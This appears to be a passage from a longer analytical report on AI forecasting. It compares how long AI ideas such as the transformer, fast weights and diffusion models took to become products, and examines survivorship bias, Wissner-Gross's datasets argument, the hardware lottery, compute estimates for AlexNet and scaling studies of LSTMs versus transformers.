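A similar table from 2015 would have included fast weights, which were then 24 years old.

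## The cases compared: choice of dates and survivorship bias

Fast weights took up to 34 years to reach a product, while the transformer took 28 months. A forecast of the next idea's engineering lag based on an average of such figures would depend heavily on the start date chosen for each idea and on which ideas are included.

### Fourteen ideas and their milestones

The last column gives the years to the first product from the first statement, the first working demonstration and the first win over rivals, in that order. "By" means the event happened on or before the date given, so some of these intervals are approximate.

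| Idea | Statement | Demonstration | Win over rivals | Product | Mass use | Years to product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference learning | 1959 | 1959 | 1992 | 1995 | Unclear | 36, 36, 3 |
| Fast weights and linear attention | 1991 | 1991 | Disputed | By 2025 | Unclear | 34, 34, none |
| Convolutional networks, photographs | 1980 | 1989 | 2012 | 2013 | Mid-2010s | 33, 24, 1 |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 1991 | 2017 | By 2019 | By 2019 | 28, 28, 2 |
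| Neural networks for speech | About 1990 | About 1990 | 2009 | 2012 | 2012 | 22, 22, 3 |
| Neural translation | 1997 | 1997 | By 2016 | By 2016 | 2016 | 19, 19, 0 |
| Statistical translation | 1988 | 1988 | By 2005 | By 2006 | Unclear | 18, 18, 1 |
| Convolutional networks, cheques | 1980 | 1989 | By 1998 | By 1998 | Unclear | 18, 9, 0 |
| Hidden Markov models for speech | Mid-1970s | Mid-1970s | 1987 | 1990 | Unclear | 15, 15, 3 |
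| Distillation | 2006 | 2006 | 2015 | By 2017 | Unclear | 11, 11, 2 |
| Diffusion models | 2015 | 2015 | 2020 | 2022 | Unclear | 7, 7, 2 |
| Deep Q-networks | 2013 | 2013 | By 2015 | By 2018 | By 2018 | 5, 5, 3 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 2017 | 2017 | 2019 | 2019, in search | 2, 2, 2 |
| Chain of thought | 2022 | 2022 | 2022 | 2024 | By 2026 | 2, 2, 2 |

Each interval is the difference between two calendar years, so it can be wrong by almost a year. For example, the transformer's 28 months and chain of thought's 32 months both count as two years. Several ideas reached mass use as soon as they became products, because a company added them to a service that already had a huge audience.

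The median lag is 18 years when measured from the first statement of each idea, and temporal-difference learning is the slowest case. The median falls to 16.5 years when measured from the first demonstration. Cheque reading then moves from joint seventh slowest to tenth, because nine years passed between the first statement of the idea and the first convolutional network trained with backpropagation.

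The median time from first win to working technology is two years, and no idea took more than three. Counting from the first win also moves hidden Markov models from ninth place to joint first, and photograph recognition from third to joint tenth. The ranking means little, because an error of one year can reorder intervals this short. The low median matters more, since it suggests that most of the delay came before specialists had seen the idea win.

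However, that result is partly due to how the cases were chosen. Every idea in the table with a win also has a product, because the table leaves out ideas that won but did not become products. AlphaGo, for example, beat all its rivals in 2016, but DeepMind never sold it. The date of a win can also depend on hindsight. The neural speech hybrids of about 1990 already slightly outperformed the standard method. If that counts as their first win, the last interval is 22 years instead of three.

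### Broad ideas and narrow ones

Deep Q-networks took at most five years to reach a product, but Q-learning itself took up to 29. Many other rows have a similar choice. They could start from a later and more complete version of the idea:

- temporal-difference learning as a general method, in 1988
- convolutional networks trained with backpropagation, in 1989, for both cheques and photographs
- deep networks for speech, in 2009
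- the encoder-decoders for translation, in 2014
- distillation with a temperature, in 2015
- large mixtures that run only a few experts, in 2017, with Mixtral in 2023 as the product
- linear attention derived from the transformer, in 2020

With these starting dates, the median lag falls from 18 years to 5.5.

Lists of breakthroughs differ in the same way. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* names four: deep neural networks in 2012, transformers in 2017, human feedback in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives the same dates for the last three but puts deep learning in 2010. The Freethink article also argues that the mechanisms behind all four existed by the 1990s, and traces the reinforcement learning in reasoning models to policy gradient methods from 1992. o1 took 32 years if counted from those methods, but 32 months if counted from chain-of-thought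 prompting.

For AGI, the longer lags are a better guide for a missing idea that starts as a rough principle, and the shorter ones are a better guide for a method that already works on current hardware.

### Wissner-Gross's six advances

In his 2016 Edge essay *Datasets Over Algorithms*, the computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross examined six of the most publicised AI advances of the previous thirty years. For each one, he counted the years since researchers had proposed the main algorithm and the years since the main dataset had become available.

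| Advance | Algorithm | Algorithm lag | Dataset | Dataset lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 years | Spoken Wall Street Journal articles and other texts | 3 years |
| Deep Blue's chess victory, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 years | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 years | 1.8 trillion tokens from the web | 0 years |
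| Watson's win on the quiz show Jeopardy!, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 years | 8.6 million documents, including Wikipedia | 1 year |
| GoogLeNet's object recognition, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 years | ImageNet | 4 years |
| DeepMind's Atari agent, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 years | A collection of over 50 Atari games | 2 years |

On average, the breakthroughs came 18.2 years after the algorithm and 2.7 years after the dataset. Wissner-Gross cautiously suggested that data may have been the limit, with useful algorithms sitting unused until somebody collected the right dataset. He thought deliberately building datasets might speed up breakthroughs by a factor of ten. If he is right, the ideas needed for AGI may already have been discovered.

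### Was data the limit?

The six advances were chosen for their fame, so they cannot show whether a good dataset turns existing ideas into working technology. If it does, most large datasets should lead to an advance. To test that, somebody would have to start with a list of datasets, including those that led to no advance.

Some of the dates are also doubtful. Wissner-Gross says programs reached human level at recognizing spontaneous speech in 1994, but Lippmann found them far behind people in *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (1997). On the Switchboard telephone recordings, a leading program got 43% of words wrong and human transcribers about 4%. Even on sentences read aloud from the Wall Street Journal, three leading programs averaged 12.6% errors and native listeners 2.6%. These comparisons probably made the programs look better than they were, because Lippmann used the best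 program for each test and no single program did well on all of them.

Microsoft claimed human parity on conversational speech only in October 2016 (Language Log, *Human parity in conversational speech recognition*, 2016). By then the error rate on Switchboard had dropped quickly, from 14% to 8.0% and then 6.6% within a few years (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, 2017). Switchboard dates from 1992, so if the advance is dated to 2016, the dataset was 24 years old instead of three, and the neural hybrid method was about 26 years old. Researchers had added other recordings to their training data in the meantime, so a later dataset date is also defensible.

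A bigger problem is that Wissner-Gross dated algorithms and datasets differently. He dated most of the algorithms by an early ancestor, because the winning system used "a variant of" it, but he often dated the datasets by their newest edition. Google gathered its web text in the same year it used it, so the lag was zero. A company that replaces its data every year will always have a dataset less than a year old, whether or not the data caused the advance. Watson's documents, which included Wikipedia, had a lag of one year because their publishers had recently updated them, but Wikipedia opened in 2001. The Atari games came from the 1970s and 1980s, and only the software for testing programs on them was new.

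Using 1992 for Switchboard and 2001 for Wikipedia raises the average dataset lag from 2.7 years to 7.7. If the neural hybrid is used as the speech algorithm, the average algorithm lag becomes 20.8 years. The average algorithm lag is then less than three times the average dataset lag, instead of almost seven times. The computers in these systems were also new, so the same method would equally support the claim that computing power was the limit.

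Another reason Watson is a poor example is that IBM had the data before it had the engineering to use it. IBM first tried its existing question-answering program on 500 old Jeopardy! questions. The text it searched contained the answers to more than 90% of them, but the program got only 13% right. IBM's engineers then rebuilt the system around more than 100 techniques, and they considered how the techniques were combined more important than any single one.

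Freethink's version of the argument ties each of its four breakthroughs to a new source of data: ImageNet, text from the web, human ratings, and "verifiers" such as calculators and compilers, which can check a model's output. But it dates each source by when researchers first used it at scale, which guarantees a short lag between source and breakthrough. Compilers, for example, existed for decades before 2024 but became useful for training only once LLMs could write programs that were sometimes correct.

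Freethink has better evidence that the choice of algorithm matters less than people think. Researchers spent about a year adjusting a state-space model in hundreds of ways until it roughly matched BERT on the same training data. This suggests that if nobody had invented the transformer, something else might have taken its place. The result does not show how long that would have taken, and the researchers had BERT's results to aim for.

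Wissner-Gross also guessed that machines might soon write long creative works and complete standard exams using existing algorithms and hardware, if they had the right training text. LLMs trained on huge amounts of text have since done both, which partly supports him. But these models also used the transformer, which Google published the year after his essay, and far more computing power than anyone was using for language in 2016. Data was probably one of several limits in most of these cases. ImageNet is the best example, because the AlexNet team said earlier image collections were too small to show what a large network could do.

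### Ideas that never became products

Survivorship bias is the error of studying only ideas that succeeded and treating them as typical of all ideas. Suppose researchers published ten ideas in 1990. Four became products, after 5, 10, 20 and 25 years, and the other six had not become products by 2026. The average for the four successes is

(5 + 10 + 20 + 25) / 4 = 15 years

Only four of the ten ideas have become products in 36 years, so the median for all ten is more than 36 years, though how much more is unknown. Even if the other six became products now, the average would be (60 + 6 × 36) / 10 = 27.6 years. The 15-year average for the first four is therefore not typical of a new idea.

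The lags of the six remaining ideas are unknown, but each is longer than 36 years. Statisticians call such cases censored. Dropping them from the calculation discards that information. Counting them as failures is also wrong, because some may yet succeed, as fast weights did after more than 30 years.

How much this matters depends on the forecaster's question. Someone who asks whether a promising new paper will lead to a product needs all ten ideas, including those that will never work. Someone who assumes AGI will arrive through some new idea can leave out the ideas that never work, because they have already assumed that this one will. They still have to allow for ideas that will succeed after 2026, so 15 years is too short for their forecast too.

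Medical researchers have measured how often promising ideas fail to become treatments. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes a study of 101 articles, published in leading science journals between 1979 and 1983, that clearly promised a major new treatment or way to prevent disease. By 2003, researchers had tested 27 of the technologies in a randomised trial, and 19 had at least one positive result. Only five were in licensed use when Ioannidis wrote, and one was in wide use. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* cites a median of 24 years from a basic discovery to the first highly cited human study, but only for discoveries that got that far. The 24-year figure alone does not show how few of the promising ideas had led to a treatment.

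Collecting more successes does not remove survivorship bias. MIT's *How quickly do algorithms improve?* describes a project that traced 113 families of algorithms through 57 textbooks and more than 1,110 research papers. The sample is far larger than Wissner-Gross's six, but the team chose families that textbooks treat as the most important.

### Why recent lags look short

The opposite error makes recent ideas seem to become working technology faster than they do. In 2026, an idea published in 2022 cannot have an observed lag of more than four years. If it takes ten years to become a product, it will not appear in a list of products until 2032.

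Suppose that researchers publish four ideas every year, and that the lags are always 2, 6, 12 and 24 years. A historian who looks only at finished products in 2026 would find this:

| Year of publication | Lags visible in 2026 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2, 6, 12 and 24 years | 11 years |
| 2010 | 2, 6 and 12 years | 6.7 years |
| 2018 | 2 and 6 years | 4 years |
| 2022 | 2 years | 2 years |

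The average falls by more than four-fifths although nothing has sped up.

*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026), a study of how scientists use LLMs, faces the same problem. It counts the papers that use each model every year and estimates when the model's use peaked. Its estimates of peak and lifespan exclude models whose use is still rising. Among recent models, this keeps the ones that peaked early and drops the slow ones, so the exclusion alone would make lifespans seem to shrink.

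The four AI ideas in the table that were first stated since 2013 have the shortest lags, at two to seven years. The table leaves out slower ideas from the same period, such as neural Turing machines (2014), because it includes only ideas that have become products.

This error hides long lags among recent ideas, but it can't explain why short lags are missing among old ones. On the dates in the table, none of the ten earlier ideas reached a product within ten years, although several of those dates are upper limits. Engineering may really have become faster. The choice of cases could also produce this pattern, because people who write about the history of AI look for the ancestors of current systems and have less reason to mention a method from the 1980s that quickly became a product and then disappeared.

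### A sample that would avoid both errors

A better study would choose its ideas by a rule that doesn't depend on what happened to them later. For example, researchers could take papers from the main AI conferences of 1985, 1995, 2005 and 2015, decide in advance what counts as a first statement and a first product, and follow every idea to the same cut-off date. To test whether engineering has sped up, they would compare the share of ideas in each group that became products within the same number of years, such as ten.

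The standard Kaplan–Meier method can include ideas of different ages. Suppose one of ten ideas becomes a product after five years, so 90% are not yet products. Four others are only eight years old, and they leave the calculation at that age because nobody knows what will happen to them next. Of the five that remain, one becomes a product after ten years, so 80% of that group are not yet products. The method estimates that 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of ideas are not yet products after ten years, and 28% are. Dividing two products by ten ideas would give only 20%, because it counts the four young ideas as if they had already gone ten years without becoming products. The method assumes that young ideas will become products at about the same rate as older ones did at the same age, which would be wrong if engineering is speeding up.

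*Identifying and understanding factors that affect the translation of therapies* describes a planned medical study of this kind. The researchers would take promising laboratory studies from 1995 to 2015 and check which therapies later had a positive result in at least a phase II trial, a mid-stage test on patients. They would then compare the successes with the failures to see whether the design of the original study made a difference.

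In AI, *Mapping the Afterlife of Future Work Statements in NLP Research* (2026) also starts from proposals instead of successes. It takes suggestions for future work from papers on language processing and looks for later papers that followed them up. Among the suggestions that somebody followed up, the median wait was two years and the average 4.85. About 79% of the follow-ups came within five years, 3% after six to ten years and 18% after more than ten. It is odd that so many more came after ten years than between six and ten. Wrong publication dates may explain part of this, since according to the paper they could account for some extreme lags. These figures leave out suggestions that nobody followed up. They also measure the wait until another paper, not a product, so they are closer to the time between a first statement and a demonstration than to an engineering lag.

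Choosing which papers to follow would be difficult. A list of papers that experts found promising at the time would have missed Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis and probably the first diffusion paper. A random sample of all papers could include such ideas, but conceptual breakthroughs are so rare that researchers might have to follow many thousands of papers to find a few.

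## Whether hardware set the pace

Scott Alexander expects new ideas to become working technology quickly, because the fast computers that older ideas had to wait for now exist. The histories only partly support him. AlexNet needed more computing power than any laboratory could have given it in 1989, but a 1960s computer could have trained the small networks in the 1986 backpropagation paper. Calculations and experiments can better separate the effects of hardware from those of ideas, because they can change one while holding the other fixed.

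### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) coined the title term for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is deep learning. For decades most researchers used ordinary processors (CPUs), which handle long and varied lists of instructions well but spend much of their time waiting for data from memory when they run a neural network. Hooker calls it a fluke that GPUs, which were designed for graphics, suited neural networks so much better.

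In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later Adam Coates and colleagues did the same task with a few GPUs. Hooker says they used two CPU cores and four GPUs, but Coates and colleagues described three machines, so her figures may be for only one. Either way, a university laboratory could now run an experiment that had needed a large company's computers, with little change to the idea.

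Engineers had tried to build suitable machines earlier. Many parallel computers of the 1980s, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, were better suited to programs that reasoned with logical rules. A few groups made chips for neural networks in the 1990s, but every revision required custom silicon, and there was no consumer market to pay for it like the one video games provided for GPUs.

Hooker argues that software also held neural networks back. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned Lisp and Prolog, languages suited to logic but awkward for neural networks. This obstacle was probably smaller than she suggests, since LeCun's group trained its 1989 digit-recognition network with a simulator it controlled through Lisp. The simulator later became Lush, one of the tools Hooker credits with easing the problem in the 2000s.

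Hooker overstates the limits of CPUs when she writes that it "simply wasn't possible" to train networks with multiple layers on them. LeCun's group did so to read digits and cheques, although training them on CPUs was impractical for large photographs. GPUs were not enough by themselves either. Hooker cites work that ran neural networks on them in 2004, eight years before AlexNet. She acknowledges that nobody can easily tell whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

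### Moravec and Sutton

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had argued since the 1970s that AI mainly lacked computing power. In a 1998 article, he estimated that a typical AI program had about a million instructions per second available from 1960 to 1990. Computers improved enormously in those years, but researchers used the gains to get cheaper machines for more people instead of faster machines for each program. After 1990, the power available to a program began to double every year, and Moravec expected AI's abilities to grow with it.

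According to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the compute used to train well-known learning systems doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, and much faster after that. These figures do not show the plateau Moravec described, but he was describing ordinary programs and OpenAI was counting famous results, so both could be right. OpenAI's older figures are accurate only to within a factor of about ten.

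Richard Sutton, who had isolated temporal-difference learning in 1988, wrote in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of chess, Go, speech or vision into their programs. He argued that this helped at first, but that general methods that could use more computation, chiefly search and learning, eventually beat those programs.

Sutton's examples are all famous successes, so they cannot show how often a general method failed despite more computation. They also don't show that ideas are unimportant, since AlphaGo needed a way to combine tree search with neural networks before more chips could help. If Moravec is right, more computing power would shorten the engineering lag for almost any new idea. If Sutton is right, it would do so only for ideas that improve with more computation, and if Hooker is right, only for those that also suit the available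 chips.

### AlexNet on a 1989 workstation

OpenAI estimated AlexNet's training compute in two ways:

- Counting the arithmetic: 1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps × 2 operations per step × 3 for the forward and backward passes. OpenAI gives the result as 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, although these rounded factors multiply to 4.9 × 10¹⁷.
- Counting the GPU time: 2 cards × 1.58 trillion operations a second × 5.5 days, at an assumed 33% of peak speed. This gives 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

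LeCun's group trained the smaller of its 1989 networks on a Sun-4/260 workstation. Reiter (1988), in *Sun 3 vs uVAXII floating point speed*, an online post, copied that machine's speed from a published table of tests on linear equations. It managed 1.1 million operations a second. Training AlexNet would therefore have taken

4.7 × 10¹⁷ / 1.1 × 10⁶ = 4.3 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 13,500 years

The true figure would probably have been higher. Counted the same way, the 1989 network needed about 6.4 × 10¹⁰ operations, or 16 hours at the workstation's tested speed. LeCun's group took three days to train it, partly because their training method included extra calculations. At that slower rate, AlexNet would have taken about 60,000 years.

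Supercomputers were much closer. *Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software* (Dongarra, 1993) lists an eight-processor Cray Y-MP, a late-1980s model, at 2.1 billion operations a second with hand-tuned code. At that speed, training AlexNet would have taken seven years. The fastest machine in the table, made by NEC, reached 15.1 billion and would have taken one year. Dongarra warns that his figures cover only one kind of problem, so a neural network might have run more slowly.

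Better ideas can partly replace hardware. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* reports that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute. With their methods, the workstation would still have needed about 300 years, but the Cray would have needed only two months. In 1989, a rich laboratory with these methods and 1.2 million labelled photographs could therefore have trained a network as good as AlexNet, but nobody else would have had fast enough hardware.

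### Karpathy's rerun of the 1989 network

The digit network was small enough for its designers to train, so it is a fairer test of what ideas could have added at the time. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it, with 9,760 parameters, and changed the computer, the methods and the data separately. The original images are probably lost, so he used the same number of digit images from a later collection, shrunk to the same size.

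A laptop trained the network in 90 seconds, about 3,000 times faster than the Sun workstation. The error rate was 4.1%, close to the 5.0% LeCun's group had reported. Training for longer did not improve the network much, so a faster computer alone would have given the group the same network sooner.

Karpathy then added newer methods, one or two at a time:

1. He replaced the way the program measured its error. The network now got every training digit right, but its test error rose slightly, to 4.4%.
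2. He used a newer rule for adjusting the weights, and the error fell to 3.6%.
3. He shifted the training images by up to one pixel in each direction, which gave the network more varied examples. The error fell to 2.2%.
4. He added dropout and rectified linear units, which AlexNet had also used. The error fell to 1.6%.

For the data test, he went back to the original methods and trained on 50,000 images instead of 7,291. Finally, he combined the new methods with the larger dataset.

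| Test error | 7,291 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 1989 | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| Newer methods | 1.6% | 1.3% |

The newer methods removed about 60% of the errors but took roughly four times as long to train. Karpathy estimated that this would have meant almost 12 days on the Sun instead of three. LeCun's group could have waited that long, so a lack of ideas mattered more than a lack of hardware on this task. The larger dataset would have been harder to use, because training with it involved about 30 times as many examples, which would have taken about three months on the Sun. The extra data would also have had to be labelled.

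The comparison favours the newer methods, because Karpathy already knew which ones were worth trying. Someone in 1989 would have had to find them among many that failed. A hundred experiments take two and a half hours if each runs for 90 seconds, but ten months if each runs for three days. Slow hardware therefore delays even ideas that it can run, because it slows the trial and error needed to find them. Karpathy also judged each change on the same test images, which probably makes the gains look a little larger than they were.

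He also tried a small transformer for images, with about as many parameters and roughly as much arithmetic as the 1989 network. It did worse than the convolutional network. After these changes he ran out of easy improvements and concluded that going much further would have required a bigger computer.

### LSTMs and transformers at different scales

The failure of the small transformer fits an experiment on language. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues asked whether better methods help equally at every scale in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They measured a newer method's gain as the compute an older method needs to reach the same loss, divided by the compute the newer one needs. If an LSTM needs 100 units and a transformer needs 10, the transformer's gain is 10.

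They trained three kinds of model on text from the web:

- an LSTM with a single layer, based on good practice from before the transformer
- an early transformer, similar to the 2017 design
- a modern transformer, with four later changes to its components and training

The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs between 1.6 and 20.5 million. The team tuned the size of the weight changes separately for each kind. They then fitted the formula

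loss − 1.9 = A × C^−α

to the best results at each level of training compute C. The number 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model could avoid, because text is never fully predictable. A larger α means that the model gains more from extra compute.

| Model | A | α | Fall in avoidable loss with 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | 27% |
| Early transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 | 34% |
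| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | 35% |

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to bring the avoidable loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. The four later changes to the transformer had a small benefit, which was about the same at every scale because they barely affected α. Most of the individual changes the team tested saved less than half the compute. Some of the savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the combined changes achieved only a 7.9-fold improvement.

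The two fitted curves for the LSTM and the modern transformer cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, which is three months of computing on the Sun-4/260. At that scale the transformer would have had no advantage. The crossing point is far below the range the team fitted, so it is only a rough guess. Still, it suggests that somebody who invented the transformer in 1989 and tested it fairly might reasonably have abandoned it, because the hardware was too slow to show its advantage.

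Gundlach and colleagues also extended their curves upward, to a training budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023. They estimated a total gain of 3,360 over the LSTM, from three sources:

- switching from the LSTM to an early transformer: 352
- giving models more text for their size, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022: 3.7
- everything else they counted, including mixture of experts: 2.6

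An earlier study by Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods produced a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Even the lower total applies only to large training runs. For a training run using 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement they would expect from hardware over ten years.

These extrapolations are fragile. The largest transformer in the experiments used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the rule of thumb for training compute, so the 2023 budget is some 60,000 times larger. When the team raised or lowered the difference between the two values of α by 25%, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Another reasonable way of making that change gave a range of 17 to over two million.

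The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline at large scale. A single layer worked better than two in these experiments, but Google's 2016 translation system used eight. The team notes that researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The experiments measured the gap widening within the tested range, and that result is much more certain than the size of the gap in 2023.

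If this result holds at larger scales, ideas and computing power cannot be given separate shares of the credit for LLMs, because the transformer made extra compute more valuable and the extra compute made the transformer's advantage large. The result also means that the measured rate of progress depends on which architecture is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers whose efficiency rises by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but does not rise when measured against ordinary transformers.

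### How much compute a new idea needs

Training a finished model takes far more compute than developing most of the ideas it uses. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations behind the pretraining of two LLMs, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he added up the compute used by all the experiments in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips used, because some ideas need many machines for only a short time.

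The original transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, on a single machine with eight GPUs. Sennrich and colleagues' 2015 method for splitting rare words into pieces took less than a quarter of that. A 2024 method that trains a model to predict several tokens at once took 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, more than it took to train GPT-3. Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no training compute. Most of the nine were ways of dividing work among chips, and some required access to hundreds or thousands of GPUs.

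About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with no more than eight H100s, a data-centre GPU from 2022. But among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, that amount grew 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. They may have used more compute simply because they had it.

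Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, unpublished trials and later papers that tested an idea at larger scale, so they understate the compute the research used. The research could still have needed less compute than the totals show, since researchers with less available would have run smaller tests. He covered only pretraining and only models whose developers published the details, so he could not include secret methods at companies such as OpenAI.

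### Ideas that the hardware already allowed

Such totals also show which ideas could have come earlier. The table below gives the time the published work would have taken on the Sun-4/260 and on the two graphics cards that trained AlexNet. The figures for the transformer come from Barnett's total for the whole paper, and those for GPT-3 from its reported training compute. The rest use OpenAI's estimates, two of which are upper limits.

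| Idea | Published | Compute (FLOP) | 1989 workstation | AlexNet's two cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 13,500 years | 5 to 6 days |
| Variational autoencoder | 2013 | At most 4.8 × 10¹⁴ | 14 years | 8 minutes |
| Generative adversarial network | 2014 | At most 5.2 × 10¹⁷ | 15,000 years | 6 days |
| Attention for translation | 2014 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 45,000 years | 17 days |
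| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 million years | 15 months |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 9 billion years | 9,400 years |

Hardware clearly ruled out GPT-3 in 2012, but it did not rule out the transformer. A laboratory with 20 graphics cards of the kind used to train AlexNet could have done the arithmetic for every experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer in about six weeks, although the cards' small memories would have made the larger models harder to train. The variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and generate new ones, could also have come much earlier. A mid-1990s workstation could have trained one in under two months, though it would have needed over a century to train AlexNet. Both ideas were delayed mostly because nobody had thought of them yet.

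Other ideas went largely unused even when the hardware was adequate, as backpropagation did for 16 years and diffusion models did for about four. Sometimes the obstacle was data, as with the photographs needed to train AlexNet. Software could also cause delays, but the best-documented one, at Google Translate, lasted only two months.

Slow hardware probably contributed to some of the doubts. For example, faster machines would have weakened Minsky's objection that backpropagation needed too many repetitions. The low opinion of neural networks in the 1990s was therefore partly due to slow computers. But slow computers don't explain the neglect of diffusion models well, because researchers already had good GPUs.

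A lack of computing power best explains long delays for ideas that work only at a large scale, such as neural networks for photographs and neural translation of real text. It explains much less about delays for ideas that researchers could have tested on a small scale at the time. Alexander's argument is strongest for a missing idea that somebody has already published but that works only at a large scale.

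### Whether today's chips would slow a new idea

Companies now own far more computing power than any AI laboratory had in 2012, but they bought it for neural networks, and increasingly for transformers. Hooker's clearest modern example is the capsule network. In 2019 Paul Barham and Michael Isard at Google reported that one was hard to train efficiently. Its unusual operations ran reasonably well on CPUs, but performance collapsed on GPUs and TPUs, which were designed mainly to multiply large grids of numbers. This made capsule networks slower and more expensive to improve, though hardware may not have decided the outcome, since they were also less accurate on photographs.

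Hooker estimates that a next-generation chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. She says a chip is worth making only if people will use it for more than three years, so designers prefer methods that are already commercially successful. Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, worries that chips built for transformers could push aside alternatives such as diffusion models for text. He recommends chips that combine fixed circuits for common operations with a more flexible part for new ones. He does not measure how much slower the alternatives run now.

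Researchers can often adapt an idea to suit the chip, as they did with linear attention. Even ordinary attention needed adapting. FlashAttention, from Barnett's list of innovations, gives the same results as the usual calculation but moves less data in and out of memory. Hardware would probably cause little delay for a new idea that mostly multiplies large matrices.

An idea with very different arithmetic would lose more time, and how much depends on the scale at which it starts to work. The hypothetical LLM that 10,000 B300 chips could train in 15 days would take about four years with a new method that needed the same amount of arithmetic but ran at a hundredth of the speed. A company might do better to spend two or three years designing a suitable chip. But a test run a thousand times smaller would take only a day and a half, so using unsuitable chips would hardly delay a demonstration.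 An impressive demonstration would give investors a reason to pay for the new chip.

The worst case is an idea that shows its advantage only at large scale, as the transformer seems to have done against the LSTM, and also runs poorly on current chips. It would look no better than existing methods in small tests, and large tests would be too slow to run, so nobody would have much reason to build the hardware it needed.

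## Delays in other technologies

Fourteen AI ideas are a small sample, so a forecaster might also look at how long other technologies took. Economists and energy researchers have measured delays for dozens of them, from steam engines to flat-screen televisions. Their main figures range from 22 to 45 years, largely because the studies measure different intervals, only some of which resemble the engineering lag.

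### The wait before an invention

To measure how long an invention took to appear, researchers have to estimate when it first became possible, because that date isn't recorded. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, argues in Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* that a delay needs explaining only if the invention was technically possible and there was a market for it. Technical possibility can depend on scientific knowledge, components, materials and manufacturing methods.

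In 2026 the writer Brian Potter used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to judge when 166 inventions first became possible. According to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), most could not have come much earlier than they did. Aeroplanes, for example, needed engines that were powerful for their weight. Such engines appeared around 1880 and made powered flight feasible by the late 1880s. The Wright brothers flew in 1903.

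Marginal Revolution says the Wright brothers flew only slightly later than was first feasible. That delay of about 15 years is short in the history of technology but long in a forecast of AGI. Steven Byrnes, for instance, allows 5 to 25 years for both the idea and the engineering.

Potter's method also relies on a language model's judgments about events that never happened. Claude learned from accounts written after each invention, which describe the parts that the successful version used. If Claude treats a part as essential when something older would have worked, it will date the invention's feasibility too late and make the wait look too short. It could also date feasibility too early by overlooking a practical obstacle, such as a metal that was too weak. People make that mistake too. Marginal Revolution notes that some inventions that seemed overdue turned out, on closer study, to need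 a precursor.

A more serious problem for AGI is that Potter's list, like any list of inventions, can include only things that somebody has invented. It would omit an idea that has been possible since, say, 1990 but that nobody has found, and AGI's missing idea may be of this kind.

If inventions usually follow soon after they become possible, the discovery wait for AGI depends on what the missing idea requires. If the idea needs the computing power of the 2020s, it only recently became possible, and somebody might find it soon. If it would have run on a 1990s workstation, researchers have already missed it for about 30 years, so Potter's result gives little reason to expect it next year. AI has had both short waits, as for the transformer, and long ones, as for the variational autoencoder.

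### From prototype to first sale

In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (2018), Gross, Hanna and colleagues followed 13 technologies from invention to wide use. They usually dated an invention to the first laboratory test of a prototype anywhere in the world. For most technologies, they then recorded when the product first went on sale in one country that was an early market. For power stations, they used the date when the first commercial plant began supplying the grid.

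The paper counted a technology as widely used when the number in use first reached 20% of its peak. If the number was still growing, the latest figure counted as the peak.

| Technology and market | Invention | First sale | 20% of peak | Years to first sale | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, US | 1885 | 1908 | 1954 | 23 | 69 |
| Solar power, Germany | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 37 | 55 |
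| Combined-cycle gas turbines, UK | 1949 | 1990 | 1995 | 41 | 46 |
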